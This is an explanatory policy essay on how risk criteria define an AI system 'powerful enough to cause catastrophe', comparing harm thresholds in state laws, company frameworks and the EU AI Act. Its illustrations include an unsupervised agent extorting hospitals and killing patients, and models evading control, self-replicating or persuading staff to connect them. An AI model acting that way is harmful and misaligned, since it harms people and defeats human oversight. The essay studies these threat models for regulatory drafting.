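# How to define when an AI system is powerful enough to cause catastrophe

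## What the phrase "powerful enough to cause catastrophe" leaves undefined

A risk criterion is a stated condition for judging whether a risk is acceptable or calls for further measures. Regulators of aviation, shipping, spaceflight and nuclear power have long set such criteria. In 2023 and 2024, AI companies and governments began to write their own for the most advanced AI models.

A criterion turns a judgement about danger into a condition that triggers an action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many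 industries require companies to keep lowering risks that fall between two such thresholds until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. With a defined threshold, two engineers who disagree about whether an aircraft is "safe" can still agree on what to calculate. The threshold is also set before the decision, which matters because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

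AI criteria have the same form, but the condition often depends on an adjective such as "powerful", "highly capable" or "advanced". "Powerful enough to cause catastrophe" is the plainest example, and people who would draw the line in very different places can all agree to it.

### An argument, a pledge and a proposal

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails. By "extremely powerful" they mean systems with "the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival". In one of their survival stories, humanity bans any AI system powerful enough to destroy it, which is in effect a risk criterion. They concede that a ban that allowed today's systems and forbade stronger ones would have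 a fuzzy line. They also invite readers to substitute their own terms, which is fair in an argument meant to map the routes to survival, but an inspector enforcing the ban could not let people choose their own terms.

Sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to assess whether a model has breached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds. The pledge covers only "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

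The signatories did not define "severe" with a number. They may base their thresholds on model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. Companies must explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The signatories therefore agreed on the form of a criterion but left most of the content to each company. Governments also left much of the content undecided. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including a view on when model capabilities could pose "severe risks". After the next summit, in Paris, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: insights from the AI Action Summit*, still listed as open questions how to measure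 each type of threshold and what to do when a model crosses one.

Company policies share some of this vagueness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and described their capability thresholds as levels that "would pose severe risk". One version of Anthropic's policy, which METR excerpts, uses defined thresholds to determine when a model is "sufficiently advanced" to need stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks and gave them a median score of 18%; a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%. Those scores cover risk management as a whole, not just the wording of thresholds, but the assessors did single out vague commitments because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept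 them.

The third, newer wording comes from *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that applying the standards will take some judgement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit sits, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a breach. Altman called the proposal a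 high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Four blanks

Anyone applying these wordings to a particular model has to decide how much harm counts, what "powerful" measures, how likely the harm must be, and what to compare against.

Cappelen and his co-authors are the most explicit about harm. Their definition of "existential risk" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI systems hold political control but allow people considerable personal freedom. Altman and Brockman would presumably count that world as a failure, since they refuse to surrender humanity's control over its own future. The two criteria could therefore classify the same system differently,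 even if everyone agreed on the facts. For readers concerned with catastrophe more broadly, Cappelen and his co-authors suggest a lower threshold of AI systems killing millions of people or more. The Seoul signatories set no such harm threshold, meaning the least harm that a criterion counts as a catastrophe.

It is not settled what "powerful" measures. The philosophers define it by capabilities, yet in one of their disaster scenarios, people have put millions of AI systems of roughly human ability in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini likewise argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* that a catastrophe would probably take "much greater power to affect the world" than present systems have. They write that this power could come from superior ability, from sheer numbers, or from people handing it over, as when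 an army gives AI control of its drones. A limit on how "smart" a system is addresses superior ability but could miss the other two sources. It also assumes that smartness is a single quantity, which some philosophers doubt. OpenAI's candidate for that quantity is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

"Enough to cause" leaves undefined how likely the catastrophe must be, and over what period. Words such as "threaten", "could pose" and "may be beyond our control" express only a possibility, which excludes almost nothing. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability might lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, because the harm may be unlikely if malicious people lack access to the model or society has built up its defences. The periods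 used to state likelihood also vary: the aviation figure is per flight-hour and the nuclear one per plant-year, while Cappelen and his co-authors consider a few thousand years. A constant risk of one in ten thousand per year comes to about 26% over three thousand years, so the same hazard can look negligible or alarming depending on the period.

The easiest omission to overlook is what the AI system is compared with. Suppose a modestly capable AI system slightly strengthens an already formidable terrorist group, which can then destroy humanity when it could not before. Cappelen and his co-authors allow that one might say something other than AI destroyed humanity. A criterion based on uplift, meaning how much a system raises a person's or group's chance of success above what it would be without the system, would count the AI system's contribution. The Seoul definition of frontier AI instead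 compares a model with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. A model can drop out of the category because competitors overtake it, without becoming less dangerous. OpenAI compares AI with people, but Altman and Brockman do not specify whether that means an average adult, the best expert, or a large organisation equipped with its own AI tools, and they expect the limit to rise as human capabilities grow.

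Koessler and colleagues offer a template that leaves much less undefined and doesn't use the word "powerful". Under it, an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do economic damage of size X. X sets the harm, Y sets the likelihood, and "add" implies a comparison with a world without the system. But estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, so drafters go back to measuring something about the system itself.

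### What there is to measure

Six terms cover most of what people mean by "powerful" or confuse with power. The example of a locksmith in a small city can illustrate all six.

| Term | Meaning | The locksmith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | What a system can do when it has a task and the means to carry it out | She can open any lock in the city, given her picks and an hour |
| Affordances | The tools, permissions, resources and connections through which a system can act on the world | Her picks, her van, the master keys that landlords lend her |
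| Reach | How many people, organisations and other systems use or depend on a system | The households and the two banks that call her when a lock fails |
| Influence | How much a system changes the world in fact, given its capability, affordances and reach | The doors that are open, or shut, because of her work |
| Propensity | What a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do | She opens a door only for someone who can prove they live there |
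| Optimization power | How improbable an outcome at least as good, by the optimizer's own ranking, would have been without the optimizer | She opens a safe whose owner would otherwise have made one random guess at a four-digit code |

The locksmith still has her capability in a prison cell, but she no longer has her affordances. An apprentice who borrows the master keys can open many doors with little skill. Propensity doesn't change what either of them could do, but it greatly affects how likely a burglary is. Optimization power depends on the result, regardless of the method. The owner's guess had a one in ten thousand chance of being right, which is about 13 bits, and the figure is the same whether the locksmith worked out the code from the mechanism or found it on a slip of paper.

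European rules already distinguish several of these. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can use to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to describe and justify their "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and outline the mitigations they would need at each tier of risk. Signatories may base the trigger points for extra testing on training compute, user access or affordances, among other things. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must also consider a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities.

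Drafters can define the threshold by compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model; the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers safeguards or limits once a model has it. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm to what people will accept. The closer a measure is to the harm itself, the harder it is to take. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter, rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, and use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also describes compute as fairly easy to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk.

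### The circular definition

The quickest way to fill the second blank is to call a system powerful enough if it could cause a catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* uses a definition of this form, which causes no problems in the two-premise argument. The first premise is then a prediction that systems with such capabilities will exist, and the second is about whether they would destroy humanity. But the definition is circular as a test for a particular model, because an evaluator must already know whether the model could cause a catastrophe to know whether it meets the definition.

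A sign barring any vehicle heavy enough to break a bridge would be correct, but it wouldn't help a driver decide whether to cross. A limit of 12 tonnes is usable because the driver can weigh a lorry before crossing, and an engineer has separately worked out what the bridge will bear.

If people have only the first kind of sign, they can apply the criterion only after the event or by guesswork. Waiting does not produce good evidence either, because a year without a catastrophe might mean that the model lacked the capability, but it might equally mean that the model lacked the affordances, nobody tried to misuse it, or the safeguards held.

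Replacing "powerful" with "capable" does not help by itself. A capability level that "would pose severe risk" is circular in the same way until someone names the ability, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Testers can look for that ability before release. Whether it would lead to intolerable harm is a separate question that people can debate using evidence. By contrast, developers can measure perplexity without knowing anything about harm, but OpenAI's statement does not connect any score to a specific harm.

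Drafters have to define the harm first, because nobody can tell whether a threshold is strict or lax without knowing what it guards against. Next they choose whether to define power by capability, access, influence or a combination. The term "prepotent AI" combines them, covering systems with effects at least as great as humanity's own that humanity could not stop. Formal measures of optimization strength could provide a general measure, and related theory covers when strong optimization becomes harmful. Drafters can base the threshold on a threat model, which describes a path from a system's capability to a particular harm, or on a single scale such as training compute. Either way, testers then have to work hard enough to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. Otherwise a low score may not mean a weak model. Last, drafters settle the legal wording, who checks compliance,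 what a breach triggers and who may change the threshold.

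## Setting how much harm counts as a catastrophe

The amount of harm is the easiest of the four blanks to fill with a number, yet most AI companies have not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. OpenAI did publish figures in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models.

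Legislators in three US states have written numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm into law. California's enacted text is available as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The other two laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

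Two researchers have proposed much higher figures. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky was looking for "tripwires", abilities dangerous enough to justify costly safeguards. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith needed a figure to define the "high-impact" failures in his argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity.

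| Definition | Term | Wording | Date and status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | A "foreseeable and material risk" that a model would "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"; alternatively, to over $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property"; in either case from "a single incident" | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
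| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Amendment signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Became law in 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the "hundreds of billions of dollars" | April 2025 version |
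| Karnofsky | Very high damage potential | A "nontrivial likelihood" of total damages to society above $100 billion, "and/or" a "substantial likelihood" of more than $10 billion | December 2024; a proposal |
| Carlsmith | High-impact failure | Power-seeking by misaligned AI systems, "collectively causing >$1 trillion" of damage | 2022; part of an argument |

As of December 2026, only California's definition is in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) gives the dates for New York's law. Illinois gives large developers an extra year, until January 2028, to publish a safety framework and hire auditors, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

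### Sixty deaths and $800 million

A hypothetical incident shows how much these definitions differ. A criminal gang uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to extort a chain of eleven hospitals. The agent breaks into the chain's network and locks the patient records while nobody in the gang is watching. Over the next three weeks, 60 patients die because their treatment is delayed. Nobody else is seriously injured. The hospitals lose equipment and data worth $800 million.

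| Definition | Does the incident meet it? | Deciding words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, on deaths; the money alone would fall short | "more than 50 people" |
| OpenAI | No | "thousands"; "hundreds of billions" |
| Karnofsky | No | "$10 billion" |
| Carlsmith | No | "$1 trillion" |

The incident meets the state definitions by a margin of ten deaths. If 45 people had died and the hospitals had lost $950 million, it would not have qualified, because the definitions require either deaths or financial losses to meet their own limit and provide no way to add the two together.

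Under the state laws, harm of the required size counts only if it comes about by one of three routes. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. The hospital attack qualifies because nobody was watching the agent. If a gang member had approved each step, the attack would probably fall outside all three routes, even if it killed 60,000 people. A drafter who copies the figure of 50 deaths but leaves out the routes will have a much broader criterion than any of the three states.

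Earlier versions of these laws set thresholds too high to include the incident. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, December 2025) gave New York's limit as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion, before the 2026 amendment replaced that text. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that a draft of SB 53 also required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Anyone checking a model against these laws therefore needs to look at the date of any summary they use.

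### Deaths or money

Deaths are countable, most people agree that they matter, and drafters can set a threshold for them without putting a price on a life. But an attack that empties bank accounts or disables a power grid may kill very few people and still do enormous damage, which is the main reason to set a monetary threshold as well.

Measuring harm in money also lets us compare it with the cost of prevention. Karnofsky writes that, in principle, safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. That comparison is hard to make when the damage is measured in lives and the cost in dollars.

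Setting limits on both money lost and people harmed implies a ratio between the two. The state laws' $1 billion and 50 people work out to $20 million per person. OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" of dollars and "thousands" of people work out to very roughly $100 million per person. These ratios affect which kind of harm reaches its limit first, though nobody has to defend them as the value of a life. Under OpenAI's figures, a purely financial disaster has to be larger, relative to a deadly one, than under the state laws.

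The definitions also differ in which losses they count. The state laws count damage to property, tangible or intangible, and New York's legislators added that a fall in the value of shares does not count. If news of the hospital attack wiped $5 billion off the chain's stock market value, that loss would not count toward New York's money limit. OpenAI's "economic damage" is broader and could include lost output. Karnofsky counts "total damages to society", which can include deaths if someone assigns them a dollar value. Even at $20 million per death, the total for the hospital attack is $2 billion. Each death would have to be valued at more than $150 million for the total to reach his lower figure of $10 billion.

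Some serious harms fit neither measure. Karnofsky gives the example of the theft of US government personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, whose most important effect was arguably on American covert operations in China. He also finds election manipulation hard to quantify. A drafter who wants to cover such harms has to name them separately, because lowering the limits will not include them.

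### One incident, or harm that accumulates

The words "single incident" exclude a large class of harm. Suppose 600 million people use a chatbot, and each has a one in ten million chance per year of dying because of its bad medical advice. That comes to 60 deaths a year, as many as in the hospital attack. The state laws would not count these deaths together, since they come from separate events.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh broadens this distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In a decisive risk, a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure systems, economic shocks and loss of trust. These weaken institutions over the years until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Under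 a criterion based only on the final shock, the earlier disruptions would count as minor.

The "single incident" wording is still worth keeping. An incident has a date and a place, so investigators can establish what happened and a developer knows when it must file a report. Without the limit, any product with enough users would eventually pass 50 deaths, as cars and painkillers do, and the criterion would mostly measure popularity. Carlsmith's word "collectively" allows harm to add up across systems and events. That suits a forecast but would be awkward in a rule for one company, because nobody could tell whose model had passed the threshold.

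A drafter could compromise between the two by adding up the harm from a common cause, such as the same flaw in the same model, over twelve months. That would also settle an argument that the state laws leave open, because none of them defines "incident". If the gang's agent had broken into the eleven hospitals one at a time, a developer could argue that there were eleven incidents, each with far fewer than 50 deaths.

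None of the definitions in the table distinguishes harm that people can repair from harm they cannot. The argument for distinguishing them is that people can learn from a disaster only if they can still respond afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a related point, that irreversible or global harms remove the feedback that gradually made other industries safer. However, reversibility is hard to judge in advance and depends on the period considered. A ruined economy may recover in thirty years, but people would have to live through those years. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe formally in theoretical work on optimization, but a regulator still needs a definition based on things it can count.

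The omission matters for stolen model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, because nobody can reliably recall them once copies have spread. Under the state laws, a theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A drafter worried about irreversible steps could drop the casualty requirement for this kind of event.

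### "Cause", "materially contribute to" or "raise the probability of"

A model is rarely the only reason for a disaster. In the hospital attack, the gang chose the victims, the model supplied the skill, and the hospitals may have kept no backups. "Cause" is the strictest of the three wordings. It appeals because it holds developers responsible only when their model made a decisive difference. But it also lets each party blame the others, and a lawyer could argue that the gang alone caused the deaths.

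California, New York and Illinois chose the phrase "materially contribute to", which allows for several contributors. The word "materially" excludes trivial involvement, such as a model correcting the spelling in a gang's ransom note. None of the three acts defines how much is material. New York's legislators preserved a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm.

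The state laws do contain one comparison with a world without the model. They exclude risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by saying that a competitor's would have given the same answer. Otherwise, every developer could use that excuse as soon as two of them had released similar models.

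"Raise the probability of" best suits decisions made before release, because the model has not yet had a chance to cause harm. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which Karnofsky quotes, similarly referred to cases where access to the model "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible. Researchers can estimate such an increase by comparing a group that is given the model with one that isn't.

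This wording needs to specify a minimum increase, since almost any useful tool slightly raises the probability of something bad. Drafters also have to decide whether to measure the increase in the probability of a catastrophe or the increase in expected deaths. Suppose the gang had a 20% chance of success without the model and a 60% chance with it. The model has raised the probability of a 60-death attack by 40 percentage points, which would probably breach a limit on added probability. But the expected number of extra deaths is 24, so the model would meet a criterion that limits expected extra deaths to 50.

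### "Could" or "is likely to"

The word "could" is useful in a definition when nobody has the data to estimate a probability, and it errs on the side of caution about irreversible harms, but it rules out very little. "Is likely to" sounds stricter, but it usually means more likely than not, so it would exclude a 10% chance of thousands of deaths, a risk hardly anyone would accept.

Legislators in the three states settled on a "foreseeable and material risk", which must be more than a bare possibility but need not be more likely than not. They did not specify a percentage or a time period. They also required large developers to describe how they identify models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer therefore has to judge whether a model could pose a risk that is itself foreseeable and material, and two careful companies might reasonably disagree.

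Summaries tend to omit these words. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as covering a risk that use of a model "could cause" the harm. The bill's phrase is "will materially contribute to", which sets a different test of both likelihood and causation. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the bill's definition as a model that "demonstrates the ability to cause" death or injury to 50 or more people. This makes the criterion a property of the model instead of the risk of an outcome, and it brings back the circular definition. It also includes an incident with exactly 50 victims, while California requires more than 50.

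Karnofsky uses two words for likelihood instead of one, and requires a lower likelihood when the harm is larger. He does not give percentages, but if "nontrivial" meant 1% and "substantial" meant 10%, the threshold in both halves of his test would be an expected loss of $1 billion. Under this test, a remote chance of a loss can trigger costly safeguards only if the loss would be enormous.

### High and low thresholds

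The money figures in the table range from $1 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of a thousand. We can conclude that a model must be far more capable to cross the highest line than the lowest only if the attackers, access and defences are the same in both cases.

Suppose that, with hospitals as they are now, an agent needs a score of 6 on some test of hacking skill to cause 50 deaths, and a score of 9 to cause thousands. In that case, a higher harm threshold means a higher capability threshold. But if every hospital in the country moves its records to one badly protected supplier, a score of 6 may be enough to cause thousands of deaths. The capability threshold of 9 would then be too high, even though neither the harm threshold nor the model has changed. Harm also depends on what a system can access. A mediocre system with permission to change drug doses in a thousand hospitals might do more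 harm than a brilliant one in a sealed laboratory.

In real cases, too, the harm depends on more than the attacker's skill. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and Karnofsky attributes its power largely to two exploits. The damage from such malware also depends heavily on how many machines it can spread to. Defences can lower the harm, and Karnofsky concludes that "No AI risk is only about AI". He argues that if AI made fraud easy, early losses might lead banks to improve their detection before the damage became very large. He also says the risk from biological weapons depends partly on society's preparation, such as controls on access to DNA synthesis.

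A low harm threshold gives earlier warning and more data, because smaller disasters are more common. If the frequency of disasters fell in proportion to their size, events with at least 50 deaths would be forty times as common as events with at least 2,000, and regulators could learn from them long before a disaster on the scale of OpenAI's threshold occurred. A company that waits for evidence from disasters that kill thousands may get none until one has happened.

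The argument for a high threshold is that strong safeguards, such as keeping model weights safe from a determined government or making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests, may take years of preparation and delay uses that would benefit many people. Karnofsky therefore wants burdensome commitments only where the damage would be very high despite the countermeasures society is likely to take, and where less burdensome measures would not be enough. A short list of extreme harms also lets evaluators work on each one properly. Frequent false alarms would use up their time and might lead people to ignore the warnings.

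The right threshold therefore depends on what crossing it triggers. The state laws set low harm thresholds, but they mainly require developers to publish their plans, assess risks and report incidents, which is far less of a burden than halting a release. Karnofsky chose his much higher figures for decisions that might delay or stop a model. A drafter can use both, with a threshold near 50 deaths for reporting and one in the thousands for halting deployment, much as companies attach stronger safeguards to higher capability tiers. Each threshold then needs its own account of who would do the harm, what access they would have and what defences they would face, since the same model may be far from one threshold and close to the other.

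## Deciding whether "powerful" means capability, access or influence

Once drafters have specified the harm, they have to decide what would make an AI system powerful enough to cause it. Suppose a company trains a model that is better than any human at breaking into computer networks. For the first month, the company runs a single copy on an offline server, where ten employees can type questions to it. Then the company starts 10,000 copies, connects them to the internet and lets paying customers direct them. The model itself hasn't changed, but whether it was already powerful in the first month depends on the definition.

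### Definitions by skill and by effect

Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines a powerful system by its skill. A system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done very well, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. The hacking model meets this definition in its first month. Many smaller systems working together can also qualify, as long as they can automate the tasks almost completely. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, an idea Turner and colleagues have formalised.

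The words "in today's world" make the definition depend partly on conditions outside the system. If banks and utilities made their networks almost impossible to break into, hacking would bring much less power, and the same model might no longer qualify. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise and that the skills that bring power can change dramatically. He deliberately includes some systems that may not be very threatening, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. A drafter who adopts his definition should therefore name the tasks and review the list from time to time.

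In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define power by its effects. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

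A system might become prepotent by outperforming the world's top scientists and engineers combined, by manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, or by copying itself and consuming resources faster than people can intervene. Self-replication may take little intelligence. Critch and Krueger compare a self-replicating system to a virus, which can destroy a much larger organism without being smarter because it only has to get past the immune system.

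Prepotence depends on what deployment would do, so the hacking model is prepotent in its first month only if releasing it would have these effects. Critch and Krueger say a system can also become prepotent while already in use, and they count that moment as a deployment. A system could presumably become prepotent without further training if people came to depend on it so heavily that they could no longer switch it off.

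A risk criterion based on prepotence would miss many catastrophes. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would change the Earth far less than the industrial revolution did, so a model that helped terrorists start one would probably not count. A system that people could have stopped by acting together, but didn't, would not count either. Prepotent systems are also not necessarily harmful. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive its deployment.

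In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A catastrophe requires less, since an AI system could attack civilisation, kill most of humanity and destroy itself without ever dominating the world. The weaker term "major strategic advantage" covers such cases because it requires only enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning serious worldwide harm and at least 10 million deaths. This definition specifies the level of harm, but it is again circular because it defines power by the ability to cause a catastrophe.

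### Capability with and without the means

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) separates skill from means more carefully, by distinguishing three kinds of capability that assume different affordances.

| Kind of capability | What it covers | The hacking model in its first month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | Everything the system could do with any hypothetical set of affordances | It can break into a bank |
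| Contextual | What it can do now, with the affordances it has | It can tell ten employees how to break into a bank |
| Reachable | What it can do now, plus what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position | It can break into a bank if it can persuade an employee to connect it |

Giving a system more affordances doesn't change its absolute capabilities, but it expands its contextual and reachable capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model in cold storage, which has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot but cannot do so until someone loads it. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, which makes the addition a reachable capability.

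The difference matters most during training. While a language model learns from a fixed collection of text, all it can do in its current context is predict that text, though its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. A criterion based on contextual capability would show almost none of this growth until the developer connected the model to something.

Absolute capability is too broad if we take "any hypothetical set of affordances" literally, because even a thermostat could start a war if it were wired to a missile launcher. A usable criterion therefore needs to specify a standard set of affordances that every model is assumed to have, such as internet access, a place to run code and a modest budget.

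Drafters also have to define where the system ends. Sharkey and colleagues include standing instructions and attached databases in the system, because these can change what it can do. A model with no skill at hacking may gain some if its developer puts the manual for a hacking tool in its instructions. They would count this as a change in the system's absolute capabilities. But if the model finds the same manual online, they would count the internet connection as an affordance and the system as unchanged.

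### Ten attempts and ten thousand

The word "can" also leaves open how often a system succeeds. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) contrasts the claim that Jian can hit a home run with the claim that Jian can hit one on the next pitch. Claims about AI models, such as that GPT-4 can pass a bar exam, are usually general like the first, so we cannot infer from them what will happen on any particular occasion.

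Suppose the hacking model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into a well-defended network on each attempt, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.999^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | about 1% |
| 100 | about 9.5% |
| 1,000 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | about 99.995% |

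The model's influence differs between rows even though its capability is the same. With 10,000 attempts, the model would succeed ten times on average. The number of attempts depends on how many copies people run, for how long and against how many targets.

When the overall chance of success is small, it is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance per attempt, so doubling either has about the same effect. A model ten times as good, with a 1 in 100 chance per attempt, would still have only about a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A criminal might find it cheaper to rent servers for more attempts than to obtain a better model.

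The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model knows a method that works, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails for the same reason. Then 10,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Real attempts are probably partly independent, and defenders may notice the early failures and fix the weakness. A failed login takes almost no effort, while a failed attempt to grow a pathogen can waste weeks of laboratory work, so repeated attempts are more likely to make up for a low success rate in cyberattacks than in biological weapons development.

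### What the EU AI Act measures

EU legislators used both kinds of measure, sometimes in the same sentence. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This measures the model, but only relative to its competitors. Because the capabilities must be "recorded", the comparison also depends on what people have tested and written down. One report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying these capabilities by combining scores from many benchmarks. Those scores don't depend on how many people use the model.

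The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either "due to their reach" or due to negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. On a strict reading, the risk must come from high-impact capabilities, so a model without them could not pose a systemic risk even if everyone in Europe used it.

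Other parts of the law, however, treat reach as an alternative to capability. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, states that a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". That "or" would include a weak but popular model, although the same sentence begins by saying that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

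Article 51 of the EU AI Act provides two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above a set amount of training compute. The Commission can also designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to these. But no one has said how much impact is equivalent to a capability. Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission must consider, and these also mix measures of the model with measures of its use.

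| Words in the Act | What they measure |
| --- | --- |
| "match or exceed the capabilities recorded" | Capability, compared with other models |
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Capability |
| "due to their reach" | Reach |
| "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Influence, observed or predicted |
| "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | The potential for effects to spread |
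| Quality or size of the training data; types of input and output (Annex XIII) | The model itself, as an indication of capability |
| Level of autonomy and scalability (Annex XIII) | Partly capability, partly how people set the model up |
| Tools the model has access to (Annex XIII) | Affordances |
| "made available to at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union" (Annex XIII) | Reach, as access offered |
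| "number of registered end-users" (Annex XIII) | Reach |

The European Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be "decisive" in whether it designates the model. The Commission could therefore reach a different decision about the same weights after a developer connected them to a web browser and a payment account.

The phrase "made available" covers businesses that could use a model, whether or not they do. A model would meet the presumption of high impact if 10,000 registered businesses had access to it, even if none of them used it. But a million people who downloaded an open model and ran it at home without registering anywhere would not count towards that threshold.

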